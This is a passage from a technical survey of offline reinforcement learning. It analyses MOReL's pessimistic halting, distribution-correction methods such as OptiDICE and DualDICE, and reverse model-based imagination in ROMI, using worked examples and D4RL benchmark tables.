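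No offline method could do much better than MOReL in the worst case. Kidambi and colleagues construct a row of states in which only the last one gives a reward, and the log doesn't show which action leads forward from the states in the middle. Any policy learned from that log has to guess there. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) lists the lack of a data-independent performance guarantee for model-based methods as an unsolved problem. The example from Kidambi and colleagues shows that any guarantee of near-optimal performance has to depend on the data.

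The floor is only useful if the model is extremely accurate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the part of $\Delta$ due to $\alpha$ equals $19{,}800\,\alpha$. An error of 0.01 per step lowers the floor by 198 points, nearly the whole range of possible returns, and an error of 0.0001 lowers it by about 2. The simulator for the running robots is also deterministic, and the total variation distance between one exact next state and a learned bell curve around it is always 1. Every state-action pair in those tasks would therefore be unknown under the formal definition. The theorem supports the method's design, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of any policy that Kidambi and colleagues trained.

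### A worked example

The floor limits how badly a policy can do, but it doesn't directly limit how often the policy reaches unknown states.

Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 1$, which makes HALT worth −100. Suppose that a safe route is worth 50, while a faster route is worth 100 but has a probability $p$ of running into unknown ground almost at once. In the P-MDP the fast route is worth

$$100(1-p) - 100p = 100 - 200p$$

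which equals 50 when $p = 0.25$. If $p$ is 0.2, the fast route is worth 60 and MOReL chooses it. After deployment, one episode in five then enters unknown ground. The theorem still holds, because the policy's real value can't be lower than 60.

Discounting makes the policy more tolerant of reaching HALT late. Suppose the fast route gives a reward of 1 per step and always reaches HALT at step $t$. Its value is $100 - 200\gamma^t$, which exceeds the safe route's value of 50 from step 138 onwards. In a 1,000-step task, MOReL would prefer a route that always leaves the known region after 138 steps to a safe one that never leaves it.

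A policy with a high value in the P-MDP can't often leave the known states early. With these rewards, a policy with a value of 60 must have an expected $\gamma^T$ of about 0.2 or less. But such a policy could still have a one in five chance of leaving the known states immediately, or be certain to leave them around step 160.

Raising $\kappa$ makes the policy more cautious. The break-even probability in the example falls from 25% to 4.5% at $\kappa = 10$ and to 0.5% at $\kappa = 100$. More generally, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) prove in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if the log covers everything the optimal policy does, a sufficiently pessimistic method trained on enough data has only a small chance of leaving the dataset support. They show that this applies to MOReL, and they call the effect a survival instinct.

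Li and colleagues also trained about 16,000 agents with five other offline methods, giving many of them false rewards that were all zero, random or the negative of the true ones. Even with false rewards, the two methods with provable pessimism kept the robot from falling for longer on Hopper and Walker2d. That supports the theory, but falling ends an episode in those logs, so a policy that stays close to long logged episodes also stays upright.

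This guarantee is stronger than the floor on value, but a designer can't always meet its conditions. A large $\kappa$ can't keep the policy out of unknown regions if even the best policy has to cross them. The proof also assumes that the policy runs in the same environment that produced the log, so it doesn't cover new disturbances such as a gust of wind or a push.

The choice of $\kappa$ also matters because the floor assumes that no real outcome is worse than HALT. If the reward function gives zero reward at every step after a robot is destroyed, the theorem still holds for the recorded rewards but does not protect against losing the robot.

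### After deployment nothing halts

Once the policy runs in the real environment, no detector checks its actions. If it takes an unknown action, the episode continues, and the policy's next action depends on what it learned in training about the resulting state.

Training may have taught it very little. Suppose that every action in some state is unknown. They all lead to HALT, so the value of each one in the P-MDP is

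$$Q_p(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

The actions differ only in their immediate reward. For example, a running robot might tip further forward than the models can handle. Pushing on earns 0.8 at the next step and ends in a fall, while bracing earns 0.2 and would put the robot back on its feet. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 1$, pushing on has a value of −98.2 in the P-MDP and bracing has a value of −98.8, so the action that causes the fall scores higher. The value of bracing doesn't include the recovery, because HALT ends the trajectory before the robot recovers.

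The problem is worse in states beyond that point. No imagined trajectory reaches them, so the policy's actions there depend on how its network extrapolates. MOReL thus teaches a policy to avoid unknown states but not how to act in them.

MOReL does teach some recovery closer to the data. Conservative Q-learning trains the policy only in logged states, whereas MOReL's imagined trajectories can pass through any state where the models agree. If a robot leans a little further than it ever did in the log and the four networks still make similar predictions, the policy can practise righting it. But the imagined trajectories begin at typical starting states and follow the policy's own actions, so the policy practises only in states it reaches by itself. An outside push could put the robot in a state where the models predict well but which the policy has hardly ever visited.

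### Replacing HALT with something real

The most direct remedy is to keep the detector running after deployment and stop the system whenever it flags a state-action pair. The P-MDP would then describe what happens in deployment, as long as the real penalty for stopping is at most $\kappa$ per step. Running four small networks at every step takes little compute. A deployed system can also compare each prediction with the state that follows, which was the better warning sign in Mittag and colleagues' tests on LunarLander.

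False alarms are much more harmful in deployment, however, because each one actually stops the policy, whereas in training they only make it a little too cautious. If the detector wrongly flags one familiar state-action pair in 1,000, and the false alarms are independent, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes will contain at least one. A policy penalised in training for reaching HALT has also learned to avoid whatever triggers the stop.

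Stopping can be dangerous too. A warehouse robot can usually cut its motors and stand still, but a Hopper that does so in mid-stride falls over, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Withholding treatment from a patient with sepsis can be fatal. MOReL gives every halt the same penalty $\kappa$, so its training objective treats reaching an unknown state on the hard shoulder of a motorway the same as reaching one in the fast lane. A designer could make $\kappa$ depend on the state, which would steer the policy towards places where stopping is less harmful. That requires knowing in advance how harmful a stop would be in each place, and the log may not contain any stops.

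A fallback controller avoids some of these problems. It might be a hand-written rule that levels a drone or slows a vehicle, and it takes over when the detector raises an alarm. It works only from some states, so the alarm has to come while the system is still in one of them. Disagreement about the next step doesn't ensure this, because a vehicle may be going too fast to brake safely well before its models' predictions of where it will be a moment later diverge. The designer also has to test the fallback without the learned model, which is unreliable in the states where the fallback has to work.

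Handing control to a person works for slow decisions, such as choosing a drug dose every few hours, but poorly for fast ones. A person might need five seconds to take over. In that time, a controller that acts 50 times a second takes 250 actions, all in states for which it has no training, so the person takes over at a bad moment. Kidambi and colleagues tested none of these remedies, so it is unclear how much any of them would add to MOReL.

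### What the 2020 experiments found

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL in 20 settings, using five logs for each of four simulated robots. Every log held the equivalent of a million steps. The "pure" log came from one partly trained policy. In each of the other four, 40% of the steps came from that policy, 40% from a noisier version of it and 20% from random actions. MOReL had the best average return in 12 settings, and the runner-up, a variant of BRAC, had the best in 5.

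| Robot | Logs (of 5) on which MOReL was best | Return of the policy behind the pure log | Best earlier method, pure log | MOReL, pure log | MOReL, log from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 1,202 | 2,774 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| Ant | 5 | 1,241 | 2,839 | 3,663 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 1,439 | 2,907 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 4,206 | 6,209 | 6,028 | 2,698 |

On Hopper, MOReL tripled the return of the policy that produced its data. Its advantage disappeared on HalfCheetah, the only one of the four environments whose episodes never end early. MOReL's caution may help less when a fall can't end the episode. The last column shows how much the method depends on its training data.

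The comparison has two weaknesses. Kidambi and colleagues took the earlier methods' results from a previous paper instead of rerunning the methods. They also chose MOReL's settings by running policies in the real simulator, as Wang and colleagues did with DOSER, although the policies never trained on those runs.

The MOReL paper also reports results for a version without the pessimism, which planned in the learned model as if all its predictions were correct. At its best, this version often matched earlier methods that used no dynamics model. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d its return could collapse after a few hundred policy updates, as the policy learned to exploit errors in the model, while MOReL's return rose almost steadily. An offline learner can't tell when the collapse has begun, so it can't simply keep the best version as an online learner could. MOReL's stability therefore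 matters more than the difference in peak returns suggests.

The return in the P-MDP also followed the real return closely throughout training and never exceeded it by much, as expected from the theorem. None of the experiments measured how often a trained policy entered unknown states or what it did there.

### Where MOReL stands now

On the D4RL benchmark, Kidambi and colleagues reported an average score of 64.4 over 12 datasets, against 54.9 for conservative Q-learning and 36.6 for *MOPO* (2020). MOPO, which appeared at the same time, uses a softer form of pessimism. It never halts a trajectory because of uncertainty, and instead subtracts a penalty from each reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty:

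$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Under this rule, a policy that briefly enters uncertain states loses a little reward, whereas in MOReL it loses all the reward that would have followed. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still described MOReL as stronger than MOPO. Later results make the gap hard to interpret. In the 2026 comparison by Fang and colleagues, MOPO averages 70.3 on datasets with the same names, nearly twice its earlier score, probably because of newer dataset versions and better tuning.

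In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test. They reimplemented ten methods and trained 20 policies with each, drawing the settings at random from the ranges in the original papers. They then measured how good a policy one could pick with a limited number of trial episodes. Six of the nine datasets covered tasks other than making a robot run, such as turning a pen with a robotic hand or finding a way through a maze. On all six, MOReL, MOPO and a related method called COMBO ranked sixth or lower and failed to beat plain imitation of the log, regardless of the number of trial episodes.

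Jackson and colleagues partly blame the poor results on settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the running tasks. They also suspected the algorithm that trains the policy inside the model. When they combined MOPO's model with a newer algorithm, the new method beat the older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest. The poor results therefore show that the 2020 scores did not predict performance on other tasks well, not that pessimism about unknown states is a mistake. Some of the older methods also had an advantage on the running tasks because they used the simulator's own rule for when a robot has fallen instead of learning it from the log.

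The idea behind MOReL has lasted better than the algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, presents MOReL and MOPO as the standard examples of model-based pessimism, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* traces the family of uncertainty-penalised methods back to them. Other work keeps the halt but drops the penalty. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) stops a batch of imagined trajectories once the model's average uncertainty passes a threshold. It sets the threshold from the uncertainty observed near the end of a warm-up period, at a chosen number of steps ahead. Stopping there makes training more efficient but doesn't by itself teach a policy to avoid states where the model is uncertain.

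### MC-ETM: halting by energy

MC-ETM, the energy-based method of Fang and colleagues, is the most direct recent descendant of MOReL. They present its energy cut-off as planning in a MOReL-style P-MDP, except that the absorbing state gives a reward of 0 per step instead of $-\kappa$.

In the worked example, a halt worth 0 makes the fast route worth $100(1-p)$, so the break-even probability rises from 25% to 50%. Where rewards can be negative, a policy may even benefit from halting. If it faced a run of −1 rewards, it would do better in the P-MDP by entering an unknown region and collecting 0. One of the lemmas behind the method states that cutting a trajectory short never raises its value, which is true only if the remaining rewards are not negative on balance. That is a reasonable assumption for Hopper and Walker2d, where the agent earns a reward for staying upright, but the lemma is stated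 for rewards of either sign.

MC-ETM also penalises disagreement between value estimates wherever the energy is below the threshold. Fang and colleagues bound the gap between the optimal policy and the learned one by the sum of two terms, one for this disagreement and one for the risk of truncation:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\Pr\left(\pi^*\text{ ever enters the high-energy set}\right)$$

MOReL's corresponding term uses the expected value of $\gamma^T$ instead of a probability, so it shrinks when the optimal policy reaches unknown states late. If that policy always leaves the known states at step 300, MOReL's term is about 10 points and MC-ETM's is 200. MC-ETM improves on MOReL in the other term, which adds up the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, while MOReL assumes the same worst-case error everywhere. This improvement depends on the assumption that the disagreement, suitably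 scaled, bounds the error wherever the energy is low.

MC-ETM averaged 80.8 over 12 D4RL datasets, slightly ahead of the 80.0 of MOBILE, an earlier method that also penalises disagreement between value estimates. Fang and colleagues did not include MOReL in the comparison. They did test the parts of their own method separately on three "medium" datasets:

| Version of MC-ETM | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Average |
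|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 107.0 | 92.7 | 76.9 | 92.2 |
| Without truncation | 93.5 | 89.5 | 73.6 | 85.5 |
| Without the disagreement penalty | 69.3 | 66.0 | 54.9 | 63.4 |

Truncation adds about 7 points and the penalty about 29. Fang and colleagues explain that a policy can still exploit model errors in uncertain regions just inside the threshold. The result doesn't show whether MOReL's harsher halt would also need a penalty, because a halt worth 0 deters a policy much less than one worth −100.

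In a test on HalfCheetah, the energy tracked the model's mistakes, with a correlation of 0.79 with the prediction error on a mixture of ordinary and artificially disturbed samples. It could therefore be a useful warning signal on a real system. But each prediction takes five to six times as long as with an ordinary network, and Fang and colleagues use the energy only in training. Like a MOReL policy, an MC-ETM policy that drifts away from the data after deployment has no halt to stop it and hasn't been trained to return.

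## Penalising the difference between the states a policy visits and the states in the data

MOReL penalises a policy when it leaves the region where its models are considered reliable. Other methods compare all the states a policy would visit with the states in the log and penalise the difference. One unusual action can then incur a large penalty if it leads the policy to spend the rest of the episode in states where the log has little data.

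### Visitation distributions and the ratio between them

A policy's state visitation distribution, also called its stationary distribution, is the discounted share of time it spends in each state. For state-action pairs it is

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\Pr(s_0=s,\,a_0=a) + \gamma\Pr(s_1=s,\,a_1=a) + \gamma^2\Pr(s_2=s,\,a_2=a) + \dots\right]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The average reward under $d^\pi$ is the policy's expected return times $1-\gamma$, so an algorithm can search for a good distribution instead of a good policy. The comparison with the data uses the ratio

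$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)} = \frac{d^\pi(s)}{d_D(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)}$$

where $d_D$ is the distribution of the data and $\pi_D$ the behaviour policy. The last factor compares actions, and most offline methods control only that one. The factor before it compares states.

### What an action penalty leaves out

Suppose every episode begins at a fork, where the behaviour policy goes left 5% of the time. A new policy always goes left, then acts as the behaviour policy does on that side. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, at the fork and zero in every later state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fork accounts for 1% of the discounted time, so the average action penalty is only 0.03. But the new policy visits every state on the left 20 times as often as the behaviour policy does. The divergence between the two visitation distributions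 is therefore about 3.0, roughly a hundred times the average action penalty, because the ratio of 20 applies at every step after the fork.

The gap widens over a series of forks. If the behaviour policy splits evenly at each of ten forks and the new policy always goes left, the action penalty is only 0.69 at each fork. After the tenth, the state ratio is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and a dataset of 1,000 episodes would contain about one that took the same route.

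*A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a policy that matches the behaviour policy's actions also matches its undiscounted visitation distribution. But a policy that matches exactly can't improve on its data, and in the forks the state distributions separate quickly once the match is only approximate.

The ratio has a limitation too, because it measures only how scarce the data is relative to the rest of the log. A log of a million transitions has about 50,000 on the left, which may be plenty to learn from, while a log of 2,000 has only about 100 there, but the penalty is the same for both.

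### OptiDICE: planning a distribution and then finding the policy

DICE stands for distribution correction estimation, and its methods all estimate the ratio $w$ in some way. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *OptiDICE*, use it to choose the policy directly. They look for the distribution $d$ that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big(R(s,a)\,d(s,a) - \alpha\,d_D(s,a)\,f(w(s,a))\Big)$$

Here $w$ is again the ratio of $d$ to $d_D$. Summed over all pairs, $d_D f(w)$ is an $f$-divergence, where $f$ is a convex function such as $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, which is zero when the ratio is 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a departure from the data. The search is subject to a flow constraint in every state $s$:

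$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}P(s|\bar s,\bar a)\,d(\bar s,\bar a)$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the time spent in $s$, and the right side is the time accounted for by starting in $s$ and by transitions into it. Without this constraint, the best solution could put nearly all its weight on the highest-reward pairs in the log, even if no policy could keep visiting them. Any distribution that meets the constraint belongs to a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{\bar a} d(s,\bar a)$.

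At the single fork, suppose the left side gives 1 more reward per step than the right. With $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the best policy under the state penalty goes left about 52% of the time, and it always goes left only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.05. An action penalty with the same divergence and weight would be at most 0.95 and would apply only once, while going left gains 99 in discounted reward, so the policy would always go left.

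OptiDICE solves the problem through its Lagrangian dual, which gives each state's flow constraint a multiplier $\nu(s)$. After rearrangement the problem becomes

$$\min_\nu\max_{w\ge0}\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_D}\left[w(s,a)\,e_\nu(s,a) - \alpha f(w(s,a))\right]$$

with $e_\nu(s,a) = R(s,a) - \nu(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')]$. The multiplier $\nu$ behaves like a value function, and $e_\nu$ like an advantage, the amount by which an action beats the value of its state. Every expectation runs over starting states or logged transitions, so training never evaluates an action the log lacks. For a fixed $\nu$, the best ratio $w^*$ is the one that satisfies

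$$f'\big(w^*(s,a)\big) = \frac{e_\nu(s,a)}{\alpha}$$

Here $f'$ is the derivative of $f$, and the ratio is zero if no positive value satisfies the equation. With $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ this gives $w^* = \max(0,\,1+e_\nu/\alpha)$. Substituting $w^*$ leaves a single convex minimisation over $\nu$. The log usually contains only one next state for each state-action pair, which biases the estimate when the environment is random. Lee and colleagues prove that the biased version is an upper bound on the true objective, and that it is exact if the environment is deterministic.

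Removing the nested optimisation improved performance considerably. The earlier method AlgaeDICE starts from the same regularised objective as OptiDICE but nests three optimisations. It scored between −2.2 and 1.2 on nine D4RL runner datasets, about the level of a random policy. OptiDICE had the best score on 7 of 15 datasets in a comparison with eight earlier methods. Its largest gains were on Maze2D, where a point must travel through a maze to a goal. It scored 155.7 on the largest maze, against 40.6 for the next best method. On Walker2d medium it did much worse than the best earlier method, scoring 21.8 against 81.1.

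### States that the plan leaves out

The formula for $w^*$ gives a ratio of zero to any pair whose advantage is $-\alpha$ or lower. If every action in a state has an advantage that low, the planned distribution excludes the state, and the rule for extracting the policy divides zero by zero. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this happens even to states in the log, and more often when the state space is large. Some earlier methods choose uniformly random actions in these states, and others don't train the policy there.

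A penalty meant to keep the policy near the data can leave it untrained on most of that data. In the fork with $\alpha=0.04$, the plan always goes left, so every pair on the right gets a ratio of zero. Weighted behaviour cloning, the usual way to extract a policy, imitates logged actions in proportion to $w$, so it would ignore the right-hand 95% of the episodes. If a gust of wind pushed the agent to the right after deployment, its actions there would depend on how the network extrapolates, even though the log covers that side thoroughly.

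Lee and colleagues found that weighted cloning works badly in practice, and argue that a robust policy needs training at least on every logged state. They instead fit the policy to the planned one across all logged states, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\log w(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_D}\left[D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_D(\cdot|s))\right]$$

This requires positive ratios, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A divergence with $f(w)=w\log w$ gives positive ratios because its formula for $w^*$ is an exponential. The policy then learns which logged actions are relatively good even in states the plan rarely visits, which is useful if a disturbance takes the policy there.

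Extraction can fail even when the ratios are perfect. *AlberDICE* (2023) considers several agents acting together. Suppose two agents do well when both go left or both go right. If each clones only its own actions from the weighted data, they will choose opposite directions half the time, a combination that is not in the plan and may not be in the log. A single policy with a bell-shaped action distribution has a similar problem when good actions lie on either side of a bad one.

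### ODICE, and what faster training gives up

Later DICE methods score higher on large tasks, mainly because they train $\nu$ differently. The term $e_\nu$ contains the multiplier at two states, $\nu(s)$ and $\nu(s')$, and the gradients through them often conflict. Semi-gradient methods drop the gradient through $\nu(s')$ and treat it as a fixed target, as Q-learning does.

ODICE (2024) keeps part of it. As *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the method adds a projected backward gradient to the semi-gradient. If $g_f$ is the forward gradient, through $\nu(s)$, and $g_b$ the backward one, through $\nu(s')$, the update follows

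$$g_f + \eta\left(g_b - \frac{g_b\cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\,g_f\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of $g_b$ that lies along $g_f$, and $\eta$ scales the rest. For example, if $g_f=(1,0)$ and $g_b=(-0.9,\,0.4)$, their sum is $(0.1,\,0.4)$, so $g_b$ cancels most of the forward gradient. With $\eta=1$, ODICE's update is $(1,\,0.4)$.

Kim and colleagues prove that the semi-gradient solution no longer satisfies the flow constraint. Its ratios in each state average to 1 under the behaviour policy, so they compare only actions. At the fork, such a method gives going left a ratio of 20 and every later action a ratio of 1, just as an action penalty would. They also find that ODICE converges to something between an action ratio and a full visitation ratio. But with the semi-gradient, no logged state has a ratio of zero for every action, so the extracted policy no longer has gaps.

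On small random problems, Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in return between the full-gradient, semi-gradient and ODICE versions once they had tuned each. The semi-gradient version scored higher in large, continuous tasks, but those scores are not evidence that penalising state visitation works, because semi-gradient methods had largely stopped penalising it.

CORSDICE recovers the missing state ratio afterwards, by solving the flow constraint for $d^\pi(s)/d_D(s)$ with the action ratio held fixed. In tasks with a safety limit, it uses the recovered ratio to estimate how much cost a policy will incur. CORSDICE stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks of a safety benchmark, while the average cost of COptiDICE, the constrained form of OptiDICE, exceeded it in all three groups of tasks. The recovered ratio makes the cost estimate more accurate but doesn't pull the policy towards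 the data.

### Estimating the ratio for a given policy

To use the ratio as a penalty on an ordinary policy, an algorithm has to estimate $d^\pi$ without running $\pi$. The most obvious estimate multiplies the action ratios along each logged trajectory, but its variance grows exponentially with the length of the task. After the ten forks, the one episode that always went left gets a weight of 1,024 and all the others get zero.

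Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, avoid the product by estimating the state ratio directly. Only the correct ratio satisfies a version of the flow constraint for every possible test function, so they choose the ratio that minimises the worst violation over a restricted class of these functions. On a pole-balancing task and a simulator of HIV treatment, their algorithm learned much better policies than one that corrected only for actions. They also send unsupported actions to an absorbing state with zero reward, which is the worst possible outcome because their rewards lie between 0 and 1. MOReL introduced its HALT state a year later.

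*DualDICE* (2019) gets the ratio from a different optimisation, over a function $\nu(s,a)$:

$$\min_\nu\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d_D}\left[(\nu-\mathcal{B}^\pi\nu)^2\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim p_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}^\pi\nu$ is the discounted expected value of $\nu$ at the next state and action, with no reward added. At the optimum, the residual $\nu-\mathcal{B}^\pi\nu$ equals the ratio $w$ for every state-action pair. The objective needs only logged transitions, starting states and samples of the policy's actions, but the log may not contain some of those actions. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) reports great optimisation difficulties when DICE estimators run inside a training loop, partly because of these missing actions and partly because the policy keeps changing.

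To measure how accurate such estimates are, Kim and colleagues trained policies on D4RL logs, estimated each policy's discounted return from the log, and compared the estimates with the policies' actual returns.

| Estimator | Error on Hopper | Error on HalfCheetah | Error on Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratio only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE, which trains a discriminator | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |
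| Recovered state ratio, as in CORSDICE | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |

DualDICE was far better than the action ratio on Walker2d but nearly twice as bad on HalfCheetah. The results in the last row come from that method's developers, so the ranking may favour it, but the spread still shows how much a penalty built on the ratio would depend on the estimator. Researchers are still working on better estimators, such as *Average-DICE* (2025), which estimates the state ratio by regression.

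### State-Aware Proximal Pessimism

*State-Aware Proximal Pessimistic Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Chen and colleagues, uses the ratio $d^\pi(s)/d_D(s)$ to adjust the strength of the action penalty in each state. An ordinary penalty has the same weight everywhere, so it can be too weak in states the policy visits much more often than the data does and too strong in states it rarely visits. The practical version of this framework (SA-PP) is SA-CQL, which applies the weighting to conservative Q-learning and estimates the ratio with DualDICE. Chen and colleagues prove a smaller upper bound on the loss relative to the best policy in a broad range of settings, and SA-CQL had the highest average return in their benchmark comparison.

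But SA-PP would not stop the drift in the fork example. The ratio at the fork is 1, so the penalty there doesn't change. On the left the ratio is 20, but the new policy acts as the behaviour policy did, so the action penalty is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 20. The adjustment helps only if the policy then chooses unusual actions on the left, where the data is thin and mistakes are more likely. That makes SA-PP a better action penalty, but it still doesn't penalise the states themselves.

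It is also unclear how much knowledge of the state distribution helps in theory. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) analyses pessimism based on the density of state-action pairs in the data, and finds essentially the same properties as in the usual form based on actions alone. This isn't a direct objection to SA-PP, because the pessimism it analyses doesn't use the policy's own visitation distribution. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) presents a newer method that also varies the strength of the penalty by state and applies it selectively to high-quality actions.

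### A penalty that uses a dynamics model

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the difference between distributions without estimating the ratio. They use the undiscounted distribution, which weights every step equally. In the discounted distribution $d^\pi$ with $\gamma=0.99$, steps after 500 have less than 1% of the weight, so a discounted penalty barely changes when a policy drifts late in a 1,000-step episode.

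Their method relies on a property of long-run distributions. If a policy has settled into a distribution $d$, then drawing a pair from $d$, taking one step in the environment and choosing the next action gives a pair that again follows $d$. The method therefore starts from logged pairs, predicts one step with a learned dynamics model, lets the policy choose the next action, and compares the results with the log. If they match, the policy's long-run distribution is that of the data. Yang and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the true difference is at most

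$$\sup_{f}\left|\mathbb{E}_{D}[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{D,\hat P,\pi}[f(s',a')]\right| + \sup_{\psi}\left|\mathbb{E}_{D}[\psi(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[\psi(s,a)]\right| + \mathcal{E}_{\text{model}}$$

The term with $f$ compares pairs one step later, and the term with $\psi$ compares actions in logged states. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{model}}$ is the model's error, which doesn't depend on the policy. The practical version, SDM-GAN, trains a discriminator to tell logged pairs from the policy's pairs and penalises the policy when the discriminator succeeds.

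Using a discriminator weakens the link with the theorem. In the fork example, nearly all the logged pairs lie beyond the fork, and one step from any of them stays on the same side. The one-step comparison therefore shows a difference only around the fork. In the theorem, $f$ can be very large there because it adds up all the later consequences, so the comparison still captures the full size of the drift. A discriminator that only classifies pairs does not scale up the difference in this way. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a Wasserstein distance, which belongs to the class of distances in the theorem, the average score fell from 75.2 to between 37 and 39. They attribute this to a lack of guidance on tuning.

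SDM-GAN's average over the nine runner datasets was about 62, below the 68 of TD3+BC. It did best on four tasks with a robotic hand, where it averaged 72 and CQL, the next best, 47. The comparison with an otherwise identical version without the penalty is more informative:

| Dataset | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest maze | 207.7 | −1.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 66.7 | 1.2 |
| Hopper medium | 62.8 | 1.5 |
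| HalfCheetah medium | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 41.7 | 56.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 30.6 | 44.6 |

The penalty prevented collapse on Hopper medium and Walker2d medium, where the data in each log come from a single mediocre policy. It lowered the score on both medium-replay logs shown here, which contain more varied behaviour, though Hopper's score without the penalty varied widely between runs. HalfCheetah scored higher without the penalty on both of its logs, and it is also the robot on which MOReL's pessimism helped least.

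### How much recovery the penalty provides

All these penalties act on the distribution a policy would have if the environment behaved as it did in the log. An external disturbance after training changes that distribution. OptiDICE assumes that $d_D$ is positive everywhere, but outside the log the ratio has no finite value. Its dual contains only logged transitions, so it can't show which action would lead back from an unlogged state.

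SDM-GAN goes slightly further because it also trains its policy on states that the dynamics model predicts, where the discriminator rewards actions that resemble logged ones. However, a typical logged action may be wrong for a robot that has just lost its balance, and the imagined trajectories are short and start from logged states.

*Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to recovery by penalising high values at states missing from the data. Its method, PessORL, is meant to lead the agent back to states the data covers, since actions that return it there then look better than actions that keep it outside. PessORL did better on the paper's benchmark tasks than methods that deal only with unfamiliar actions. A lower value can mark an unfamiliar state as bad, but choosing an action that leads out of it also requires an accurate estimate of where each action goes,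 and the data contains no transitions from that state on which to base one.

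## ROMI: imagining paths that lead into the data

PessORL has no transitions that lead out of unlogged states, but a learned dynamics model can generate imagined ones. Most model-based methods run the model forwards from logged states, so the imagined paths mainly lead out of the data. ROMI (Reverse Offline Model-based Imagination) generates paths backwards from logged states, so every path ends in the data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*.

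### Why the direction matters

Suppose a model imagines five steps forward from a logged state $s_0$ and ends in an unlogged state $s_5$. The Bellman equation computes the value of each imagined action using the value of the state it leads to. Neither the log nor the imagined data contains any action taken in $s_5$, so the network has to extrapolate the value of $s_5$. If that value is too high, the error passes back along the path to $s_0$, and the policy learns to leave the data. MOReL's halt and MOPO's penalty guard against this, but both rely on a detector that can fail.

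If the path runs in reverse, from $s_5$ to $s_0$, every state that an imagined action leads to has an action of its own in the data. Nothing in the data leads to $s_5$, but the Bellman equation doesn't depend on how an agent reached a state.

Wang and colleagues compare a forward path that leads to $s_5$ with a reverse path that begins there. If the network overrates $s_5$, the forward path draws the policy there, while the reverse path does no harm because it contains no action that leads to $s_5$. If the network doesn't overrate $s_5$, the forward path changes little, while the policy learns from the reverse path how to get from $s_5$ to the data. If $s_5$ is itself a logged state with a good route onwards, either path can join the two routes.

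### How ROMI works

ROMI first trains a reverse dynamics model, which predicts the previous state and the reward from the next state and the action:

$$\hat p(s,r\,|\,s',a) = \hat T_r(s\,|\,s',a)\;\hat p(r\,|\,s,a)$$

ROMI fits this model to the logged transitions by maximum likelihood. It trains seven networks, keeps the five that do best on held-out transitions, and picks one of them at random at each imagined step.

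The second step trains a rollout policy $\hat G(a|s')$, which proposes actions that could have led to $s'$. The policy is a variational autoencoder fitted to the log, so it produces varied actions that still resemble logged ones. In Maze2D and Hopper, where the reverse model is accurate, ROMI picks actions at random instead.

ROMI then draws a logged state $s_0$ and works backwards:

$$a_{-1}\sim\hat G(\cdot\,|\,s_0),\qquad (s_{-1},r_{-1})\sim\hat p(\cdot\,|\,s_0,a_{-1})$$

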